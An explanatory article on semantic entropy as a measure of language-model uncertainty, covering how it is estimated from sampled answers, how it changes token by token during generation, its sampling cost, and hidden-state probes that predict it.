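# Language models that track semantic entropy while they generate

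## What is semantic entropy and how is it measured?

Semantic entropy measures how widely a language model's possible answers to a prompt spread over different meanings. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on the next, its semantic entropy on that question is zero because both answers mean the same thing. It would be higher if the model answered "Rome" on one of those runs. Three researchers at the University of Oxford introduced the measure in 2023 to help judge when to trust what a model writes, and it has since become a standard baseline for methods that detect false answers.

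The original method works from outside the model by generating several complete answers and comparing them, which takes computing time and gives a result only once the answers exist. Newer research tries to obtain the same or similar information inside the model while it is still generating text. A system could then use the estimate to decide whether to answer, think longer, ask the user a question or withhold an answer. No single established architecture does all of this. The evidence comes from separate work on small classifiers that read a model's internal state, extra trained modules, small experimental networks and tests of abstention. Much of that work uses the original measure as a target to predict or a baseline to beat.

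### Next-token probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as this loop. The model computes the probabilities through many layers. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prefix, and the last layer's hidden state for the final token determines the probabilities for the next one.

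*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) illustrates the last step with a toy example in which the prefix is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words. The model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would write "cat" every time. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, most systems instead divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities, then draw a token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50.

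Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number:

H = − Σ p ln p, summed over all the possible outcomes.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The three-word distribution has an entropy of 0.45 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.85 at temperature 1 and 1.03 at temperature 2, against a maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. These are values of token entropy, the entropy of the distribution over the next token, and they depend on the temperature. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) treats a change of temperature as a change of language model.

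### Why token probabilities mislead

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Entropy computed over whole answers measures uncertainty about wording as well as meaning, because different strings can have the same meaning and the model divides its probability among them.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. Now suppose the 0.4 belongs to "It's Paris" instead of "Rome". The entropy over strings is still 0.94, because it depends only on their probabilities, so anyone using it to decide whether to trust the answer would treat the two cases alike. But the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on Paris, and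 the entropy over meanings is only 0.33.

Token entropy has the same defect, and it can be worse at a single position. A model that is about to answer "Paris" may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the first token can have high entropy even when the answer is settled. Low token entropy doesn't mean the answer is settled either, because a model may open with "The capital is" on every run and then name different cities.

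### Sampling and grouping

Kuhn and colleagues therefore defined the entropy over meanings directly. Write *x* for the prompt, *s* for a possible answer and *c* for a set of answers that share a meaning. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the ways of expressing it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer s in c.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

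SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over every meaning c.

Researchers can't compute semantic entropy exactly, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They estimate it from a sample, usually of ten answers to the same prompt.

The sampling temperature has to be high enough for alternative answers to appear and low enough for them to make sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the source passage, and the accuracy of the grouping step fell from over 92% to 61%. The group's later work samples at temperature 1 and excludes the least likely tokens.

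Answers are grouped by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that each can be inferred from the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "Paris is the capital of France." A separate model tests for entailment. In 2023 this was a version of DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model, already fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand for each of two datasets, the classifier matched their labels about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other.

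The algorithm sorts the answers into semantic clusters one at a time. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new one. Sorting ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. Comparing against only one member of each cluster assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, which a fallible classifier does not guarantee, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this and reported that it caused no noticeable problems in practice. The method has changed little since. The semantic entropy detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting false output, still checks entailment in both directions, sums weights and computes an entropy, but it uses a different small model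 as the judge.

### Two ways to compute the number

Once the clusters exist, there are two main ways of giving each one a probability.

The simpler is to count. If a cluster holds *n* of the *M* sampled answers, its estimated probability is *n*/*M*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, called the result discrete semantic entropy. It needs nothing from the model except text, so it works on commercial systems that hide their probabilities. Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of six, three and one:

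| Cluster | Answers | Estimated probability p | − p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. If ten answers are all paraphrases of one another, they form a single cluster with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If each answer has a different meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

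The divisor has to be the number of samples, as in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) prints the number of clusters instead, apparently by mistake. Dividing by that number would give cluster A in the example a "probability" of 6/3, or 2.

The other estimator uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers it generated. One adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and divides by the total over all the samples:

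P(C | x) = (sum of p(s | x) over the samples in C) / (sum of p(s | x) over all samples).

The entropy formula then applies as before. Suppose each of the six answers in cluster A has probability 0.5, each of the three in B has 0.3 and the single answer in C has 0.2. The sums are 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the shares are 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.71 nats. This is lower than the counting estimate because the model gave each answer in B and C less probability than each answer in A, which reduces the shares of B and C.

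Those individual probabilities are usually adjusted for length, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token and makes long answers look improbable merely for being long. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which gives both answers 0.9, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. The averaging also explains the division by the total, since two such answers in one cluster would otherwise add up to 1.8.

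The 2023 paper used the unweighted average of −ln p(C | x) over the clusters found. Read literally, this formula gives an improbable cluster the same weight as a probable one. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to London, the formula returns 1.20 nats, but the true entropy is 0.33 nats. The Oxford group replaced it with the weighted version, which gave much better results in their tests, according to the group's blog post on the 2024 paper, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

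The choice between the counting and weighted estimators seems to matter less. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two estimators detect errors about equally well, and McCabe and colleagues found that the estimators' values track each other closely on average.

### What ten samples miss

Both estimators leave out any meaning that does not appear in the samples, and a meaning that the model would produce one time in thirty will probably not appear in ten. With *r* possible meanings and *n* samples, the counting version underestimates the true entropy by about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) nats on average, a classical result that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates. For three meanings and ten samples, that is 0.1 nats. The formula holds for large samples, so it is only a rough guide at ten, and in practice nobody knows *r*.

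McCabe and colleagues measured the gap on five open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Since the true value is unknown, they used the weighted estimate from 100 samples in its place. On average, the counting estimate from ten samples was lower than this 100-sample estimate. The gap was widest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have many acceptable answers. The mean squared error there ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models.

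Their remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the meanings that appear exactly once in the sample. In the example above, one answer in ten has such a meaning, so a standard estimate is that the sample covers about 90% of the distribution. Scaling the cluster probabilities down accordingly and giving extra weight to the rare ones raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' version adds a second estimate of the number of meanings, and it cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. *SENECA* (2026), a later paper on the small-sample problem, points out that no unbiased estimator of this kind of entropy exists in general, so no correction removes the bias completely.

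If ten sampled answers all agree in meaning, the estimated entropy is zero, but the true entropy may be higher. Underestimating entropy does little harm when detecting wrong answers, as long as the estimates still rank questions in roughly the right order. It matters more when the estimate is used as a training target or when a fixed threshold triggers some action.

### Does it detect wrong answers?

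Studies in this field mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers scored 0.79 and 0.66, respectively. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. According to the blog post, software bugs had made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

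The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, applied the method to a narrower task: detecting confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change when the question is asked again. In the study's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, even though the prompt is the same. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation.

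Farquhar and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They used questions from five datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (general knowledge), NQ-Open (real Google Search queries) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics problems). Some of these datasets supply supporting passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each of 400 test questions per dataset, they sampled ten sentence-length answers to compute the entropy and one more at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer. GPT-4 judged whether that answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer.

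"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" compares semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers and ignores their meaning. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer will be correct. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for embedding regression. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

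The comparison with naive entropy is the most informative of the three because both methods start from the same samples and differ mainly in the grouping. Grouping by meaning raises AUROC by about ten points. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but well short of reliable, because given one wrong answer and one right one, the score ranks them in the wrong order about a fifth of the time.

Part of that shortfall comes from errors the method was not designed to catch. The researchers scored it against all wrong answers, including those that a model repeats on every run because it learned something false, and they regard the result as a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations specifically. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial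 intelligence* (2024). Grouping can also fail, for instance when the judge treats a full date and the year alone as different answers. The procedure suits answers that make a single point, so the team had to break biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims first.

The models in these tests are now old. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the TriviaQA test on newer small models and found an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, 0.82 for Ministral 8B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. Semantic entropy therefore still works as a signal, though its performance varies more between models than the 2024 figures suggested. The newer test also covers only models of at most 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions, which is far from how people use the leading systems of 2026.

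### What kind of uncertainty it is

Statisticians commonly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data and would remain even with more training data. A model that gives five different functions for an obscure protein lacks knowledge, but one that gives five different answers to "Who won the match?" may have all the knowledge it needs and be unable to tell which match the user means. Semantic entropy is high in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty on its own.

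The literature does not agree on whether semantic entropy measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues decline to draw the distinction, yet they describe the errors they detect as the result of missing knowledge, which sounds epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as aleatoric. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the second paper uses a Bayesian definition in which epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the different versions of a model that the training data would allow. Semantic entropy is computed from samples of one fixed model, so under that definition any spread it finds counts as aleatoric, including spread that better training would have removed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out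 that the split is a modelling convention and that the same variability can carry either label depending on the model one assumes. The difference still matters for a system that has to act on the estimate, because asking the user a question can clear up an ambiguous request but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

Semantic entropy measures how spread out the sampled meanings are, not the probability that an answer is wrong. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats is not such a probability, and someone has to check it against known answers before claiming, for example, that one in five answers with that score will be wrong. A high AUROC does not replace this check, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

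### The cost of sampling

Kossen and colleagues estimate that the method takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, because it needs 5 to 10 generations for each question. OATML estimates roughly ten times as much once the comparisons between answers are included, and considers about five samples enough for most purposes. The extra computation may be acceptable for a one-sentence reply. It is harder to justify when the answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, and harder still if a system re-estimates entropy at many points along the way, since each estimate would require another set of completions.

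This is the main reason for examining the model's hidden states. Once a language model has processed a question, it has computed the hidden states from which all ten sampled answers would start. If those states contain information about how far the answers will diverge, a small classifier could extract it in a single pass. Kossen and colleagues proposed this method and estimated that it adds almost no computation.

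## What can be tracked from one token to the next?

Semantic entropy is defined for a prompt, so its value doesn't change while the model writes an answer. A system that monitors its own output needs a value at each point in the text, and the natural candidate is the uncertainty about the answer's meaning that remains given the text so far. Most of the evidence about this quantity comes from experiments that stop the model partway through an answer, sample many continuations and compare them.

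### Remaining semantic entropy

Take a prompt *x* and the first *t* tokens of an answer, y₁…yₜ. If the model continued from that prefix many times, the finished answers would fall into semantic clusters, just as they do when it starts from the prompt alone. Write p(c | x, y₁…yₜ) for the probability that the finished answer has meaning *c*. Remaining semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution:

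Rₜ = − Σ p(c | x, y₁…yₜ) ln p(c | x, y₁…yₜ), summed over every meaning c.

Before the first token, R₀ equals SE(x), the semantic entropy of the prompt. By the end of the answer, the meaning is fixed and this quantity is zero. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity for questions whose answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, so that a simple parser can group the answers.

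A standard identity from information theory connects the two values:

SE(x) = I(C; Y₁…Yₜ | x) + E[Rₜ].

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the prefix and the final meaning, which is how much the first *t* tokens reduce uncertainty about that meaning on average. The second is the average remaining entropy over all prefixes of that length, weighted by the probability that the model writes each one. Mutual information is never negative, so the average remaining entropy cannot exceed the semantic entropy of the prompt. This average also cannot rise as *t* grows, because a longer prefix contains the shorter one.

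In the earlier example, ten sampled answers fell into clusters of six, three and one, with a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. If those shares are the true probabilities and every answer begins "The answer is", the prefix gives no information about the meaning after these three words, and the remaining entropy is still 0.90 nats. The next word names the answer, so whichever word the model writes, the remaining entropy drops to zero and the prefix has given all 0.90 nats of information about the meaning.

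### Why the value can rise

The identity constrains only the average. Suppose instead that seven of the ten answers open with "It is" and three with "Probably", as follows:

| Opening | Answers in A, B and C | Probability of the opening | Remaining semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is" | 5, 2, 0 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| "Probably" | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Average | | | 0.75 |

The opening reduces semantic entropy by 0.15 nats on average. But if the model writes "Probably", the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.10 nats, because that word leads to all three meanings equally often.

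The probability of each meaning, averaged over the possible next tokens, always equals its current probability. For cluster A, 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6. Different next tokens can therefore move the distribution in different directions, and some make it more even. A token that the model was certain to write leaves it unchanged. More generally, the average drop in remaining semantic entropy at each step cannot exceed the token entropy. High token entropy doesn't guarantee a drop, though, since the model may only be choosing between two wordings of the same meaning.

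Entropy alone also doesn't identify the most probable meaning. A model that puts 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on another has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and the entropy is the same if those probabilities are later swapped. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in sixteen open models answering mathematics and science questions. They sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens of reasoning and recorded the whole distribution over answers. Two models with nearly the same entropy curve on the same question could still have different leading answers during the reasoning. A tracker that already has the samples can store the leading meaning with almost no extra computation.

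### The commitment problem

In the example, the remaining entropy is zero after the word that names the answer, even if the model wrote answer C, which it would give only one time in ten. A detector that reads the value at that point would treat the model's guess the same as an answer it always gives.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took a single answer from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and at each token sampled new endings both from the token the model had written and from its likely alternatives. On one multi-step reasoning question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, after which the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, which was wrong. A tracker that started after token 34 would have measured low semantic entropy.

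Herbold and Lemmerich describe the same difficulty in general terms. If a model starts about half its answers with "foo" and half with "bar", the entropy measured along a "foo" answer leaves out everything that could have followed "bar".

The tracker can avoid this problem by storing the value from before the commitment. Alternatively, it can estimate the prompt's semantic entropy at every token, so that the number doesn't depend on which answer the model is writing. A probe could be trained to make this estimate, with the prompt's semantic entropy as its target at every position.

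To store the earlier value, a system must know when the model commits to an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* defines this point as the first from which one answer keeps at least a set probability (0.8 in the experiments) until the end, so it can only be computed afterwards. There is also no typical position to rely on, since the standard deviation of the position was 0.32 of the reasoning length between runs of one model on one task, compared with 0.16 between models. A live system would have to keep a history of its estimates and look back over it when a claim is complete.

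A model that tracks semantic entropy would also have to record the source of each token. If a search result enters the prefix and answers the question, the remaining entropy falls because the system has new information, so the old value is out of date. If the entropy falls because the model sampled one word rather than another, the old value is the one that matters.

The same applies when a model works through a problem before answering, because the definition of remaining semantic entropy already accounts for the reasoning still to come. If the model reliably reaches the right answer, nearly every continuation ends there, and the value is low from the start. A large drop halfway through means that sampling differently could have led to a different answer, so the drop is not in itself a sign of progress.

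*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* tests whether the right answer becomes more probable as the entropy falls. For each run, the researchers computed the correlation between the remaining entropy and −ln p of the correct answer, which is positive when the two fall together. They tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base version, which has only had its initial training on text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation averaged −0.32 for the base version and 0.76 for the instruction-trained version. On harder algebra problems, the averages were −0.39 and 0.49.

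A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on the algebra. The experiment cut reasoning off at 600 tokens and counted unreadable answers as a separate category, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a falling value shows only that the model is converging on something.

### Topics settled before the first token

For some prompts, there may be little left to track once the model starts writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 completions of each open prompt from an instruction-tuned model and a base model at temperature 1, and recorded the topics.

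In all eight cases, the instruction-tuned model's most common topic made up a larger share of its answers than the base model's did, and it produced fewer topics overall. G. and Lindsey call the spread of topics semantic entropy, although they grouped answers by topic and did not test for entailment. In the terms used here, the instruction-tuned model's R₀ was already low, whereas much more of the base model's topic was determined during generation.

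These counts show a narrower choice, but a second experiment gives better evidence that the model had already chosen. The researchers started the answer with a few words such as "Haggis is" and let the model continue. Those words fit the prompt about haggis but usually conflict with whatever the model would have written about after the open prompt. The instruction-tuned model's token entropy over the following text was higher after the open prompt in every case. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed a choice it had not yet made.

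The intended topic also seems to be stored at the prompt's tokens. A third experiment asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had started its answer. The researchers replaced the data that the model's attention layers had stored for the open prompt with data from the prompt naming the inserted topic. In five cases where the model had detected the insertion, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99, this replacement reduced the probability to below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth. If intentions are stored this early, a tracker might be able to read them before the model begins its answer.

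Token entropy and remaining semantic entropy can also move in opposite directions. Inserting "Haggis is" settles the topic and so lowers uncertainty about meaning, but it raised the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty about the next token. Token entropy also depends heavily on who wrote the prefix. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. A threshold set on a model's own replies would therefore be unsuitable for text that includes documents or another model's output.

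Token entropy might still help with the commitment problem. G. and Lindsey found that it tends to rise after a token that was more surprising than the model's uncertainty would predict. An unlikely guess might therefore raise token entropy even after the remaining semantic entropy has dropped to zero. They did not test this on factual answers, and their prompts about foods and sports had no wrong answers. The models they used were also well behind the leading systems of 2026.

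### Following the spread word by word

The most direct test of a running estimate comes from research on conversation. Listeners can often sense points where a reply would fit, even if the speaker carries on. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (September 2026), Umair and de Ruiter tried to predict those points from changes in the spread of possible continuations.

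They used recordings of 55 stretches of speech, to which 118 people had listened, saying "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. This gave 5,195 positions between or after words, of which the researchers labelled 842 as openings. At each position, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 25 short continuations of about five to ten tokens. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, then allowed the researchers to compute a score:

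U = − (1/K) Σᵤ ln Σᵥ exp(Sᵤᵥ / τ).

Here *K* is the number of continuations, Sᵤᵥ is the similarity between continuations *u* and *v*, and τ is a scaling constant. The score rises as the continuations become less alike. With *K* = 25 and τ = 1, the score is −4.22 if the continuations are all identical and −3.29 if they have no similarity to each other.

The detector looks for an unusually large change in the score, in either direction, compared with the preceding words, and ignores the score's level. A word can narrow the range of what the speaker may plausibly say next, and a correction or qualification can widen it again.

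Umair and de Ruiter report F0.5 scores, which combine the share of flagged positions that are real openings with the share of real openings flagged, giving more weight to the first. Flagging every position would score about 0.19. Their method averaged 0.545 over 2,304 combinations of settings. With the same detection rule, token entropy averaged 0.319, and a measure based on the token probabilities of the same 25 continuations averaged 0.328. Their method's worst combination scored 0.385, above the best result from either alternative. This is good evidence that differences in meaning provide information that token probabilities don't, although the dataset is small and entirely in English.

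Two continuations per position did almost as well as 25, with an average of about 0.54. This suggests that detecting changes could require little computation, but two samples would measure semantic entropy itself poorly, since the counting estimate could only be 0 or 0.69 nats. The choice of detection rule accounted for about 75% of the variance in F0.5, far more than the choice of embedding model or sampling temperature, so anyone building a tracker would need to put as much work into interpreting the curve as into producing it.

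This score measures the spread of the next few words, so it differs from remaining semantic entropy, which concerns the meaning of the finished answer. The words also came from human speakers rather than the model's own distribution, so the spread is not guaranteed to fall on average.

### Text that makes many claims

A paragraph has no single meaning to be uncertain about. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, for biographies, it doesn't work to stop before each sentence, sample it several times and compute the entropy of the results. One sample may describe the person's family and another their profession. The entropy is then high because the model could present the facts in several orders, even if it would get all of them right.

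One method splits the text into factual claims and writes questions that each claim might answer. The model answers each question afresh several times, and the method computes semantic entropy over the answers. If a biography gives a birthplace, for example, the system asks where the person was born and checks whether the answers agree. Researchers tested this on 21 biographies that GPT-4 wrote about people with little online coverage, and labelled the 150 resulting claims true or false by hand.

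This also avoids the commitment problem. The new question does not contain the claim, so the model has to choose its answer again, and if it guessed a birthplace the first time, it may now give a different one. The method measures the semantic entropy of a new prompt, so the question's wording matters. A vague question can produce varied answers about a fact the model knows.

A system can generate questions about a claim only once the claim is complete, so it can check a sentence before showing it to the user but can't flag an error while the model is still writing the sentence. The biographies contained about seven claims each. With one question per claim and ten answers per question, checking a biography requires roughly 70 short answers, in addition to extracting the claims and writing the questions.

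### The cost of sampling along the way

Continuations from early in an answer are long and those from near its end are short. For an answer of *K* tokens, with *N* continuations sampled every *s* tokens, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* puts the number of extra tokens on the order of NK²/s. Doubling the length of the answer therefore quadruples the cost. The table gives the cost for a 1,000-token answer and ten continuations at each point, assuming that each continuation is as long as the rest of the original answer:

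| Where the system samples | Continuations | Extra tokens | Multiple of the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every token | 10,000 | 5,005,000 | 5,005 |
| Every 16 tokens | 630 | 317,520 | 318 |
| Every 100 tokens | 100 | 55,000 | 55 |
| At the prompt only | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Once, 50 tokens before the end | 10 | 500 | 0.5 |

These figures don't include the work of grouping the answers at each point. Even short continuations are slow to sample if there are enough of them. In the turn-taking study, sampling 25 short continuations took an average of 9.86 seconds per position, so a thousand positions would take about 2.7 hours on the same set-up. Sampling at every token is useful for research but far too slow for a working system.

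Sampling at one chosen point takes much less compute. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished chain of reasoning at a fixed fraction of its length, regenerates the rest and checks whether the same answer returns. Correct answers return more often than wrong ones. A single new ending cannot measure entropy, but it tests whether the answer depended on the tokens sampled after the cut.

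Another option is to shorten the continuations. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) stops the reasoning after each step, adds the marker that ends it and makes the model answer. Sampling several answers this way at each step would give a distribution over answers, using a few tokens per sample. That distribution describes what the model would answer now, which can differ from the answer it would reach by reasoning further. Halfway through a long calculation, the forced answers may vary even if almost every full continuation would reach the same result.

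Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, so they normally produce intermediate answers along the way. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) computes semantic entropy over the successive answers within one run and finds that it is generally higher when the final answer is wrong. This needs no extra runs, but it measures how much one answer changed during refinement, not how much answers from separate runs would differ.

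For an ordinary language model, the point where useful sampling takes the least compute is just before the word that fixes the answer, but the position of that word isn't known in advance. The system could sample multiple continuations only where token entropy is high, or use a probe to estimate semantic entropy without sampling.

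## Can semantic entropy be read from a model's hidden states?

A small classifier can predict from a model's hidden state whether its sampled answers would vary in meaning, even before the model writes anything. Kossen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with what they call semantic entropy probes, and later studies have tested such probes on newer models. The probes detect wrong answers less well than sampling does. It is also unclear how much their predictions depend on the model's own uncertainty rather than on obvious features of the question.

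### Training a probe

Training requires a set of questions but no correct answers. For each question, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers once by greedy decoding, and the system stores the hidden state from one layer at one token.
2. The system samples ten more answers at temperature 1 and estimates their semantic entropy by counting.
3. A threshold turns that entropy into a label, "high" or "low".

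A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the stored state *h*:

p(high | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here *w* holds one learned weight for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a learned constant. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples.

The threshold is chosen to minimize the total squared distance between each question's entropy and the average of its group. If six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0 nats, splitting them between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.26, while splitting them into equal halves gives 1.27. The first four questions are therefore labelled "low" and the last two "high". In the researchers' tests, equal halves worked only slightly worse.

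Because of this labelling, the probe outputs the probability that entropy is above the threshold, so a score of 0.9 does not mean an entropy of 0.9 nats or a 90% chance of error. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences, so they had to sample 10,000 to 20,000 answers per model to make the labels. A developer does this sampling only once, before training the probe.

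### Where to take the reading

Kossen and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of either the prompt or the answer. Estimating semantic entropy from the prompt's last token lets a system decline a question before writing anything. Waiting until the end of the answer takes little extra computation, and the hidden state then also reflects what the model wrote.

In both cases, the probe is trained to predict the semantic entropy of the prompt. Even a probe applied at the end of the answer therefore estimates how much the model's answers would vary if it started again, which avoids the commitment problem.

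A probe for remaining semantic entropy would need different labels, computed from continuations sampled at many points in each training answer. That much sampling takes too much compute to do for every reply to a user, but it may be feasible for a training set.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) applies semantic entropy probes at every token and at many layers, in systems that answer from retrieved documents. The method compares the probe's output at the current token with its outputs at the document tokens the model attends to most. It also measures how much the output changes across each feed-forward block, the part of a layer thought to store learned facts. Wang reports that the method detects false output with 3 to 10% better accuracy than the detector it modifies. This doesn't show that the probe's value at a given token matches the spread of continuations from that token.

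New information can also enter the prefix partway through a task. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) therefore takes the model's hidden states after it has read a web search result, from an early, a middle and a late layer, and labels them by semantic entropy.

### How well probes predict entropy

The 2024 tests covered Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. For short answers, probes on the hidden states at the end of the answer separated high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. The AUROC was slightly lower for probes at the last prompt token.

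Later layers generally worked better for short answers, but middle layers were often best when the model wrote full sentences. The researchers suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a sentence may depend on grammar. They also found semantic entropy easier to predict from hidden states than correctness.

Some of the highest scores came from probes for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, where even probes on early layers did well. Kossen and colleagues think this is probably because BioASQ contains many yes-no questions. The answers to these normally have only two possible meanings, so their semantic entropy tends to be low, and a probe could do well merely by recognising yes-no questions.

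They also tested whether the probe was relying on such shortcuts by adding TriviaQA's supporting passages, which contain the answers, to the prompts. The passages raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's scores, which had clustered around 0.9, fell as well, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

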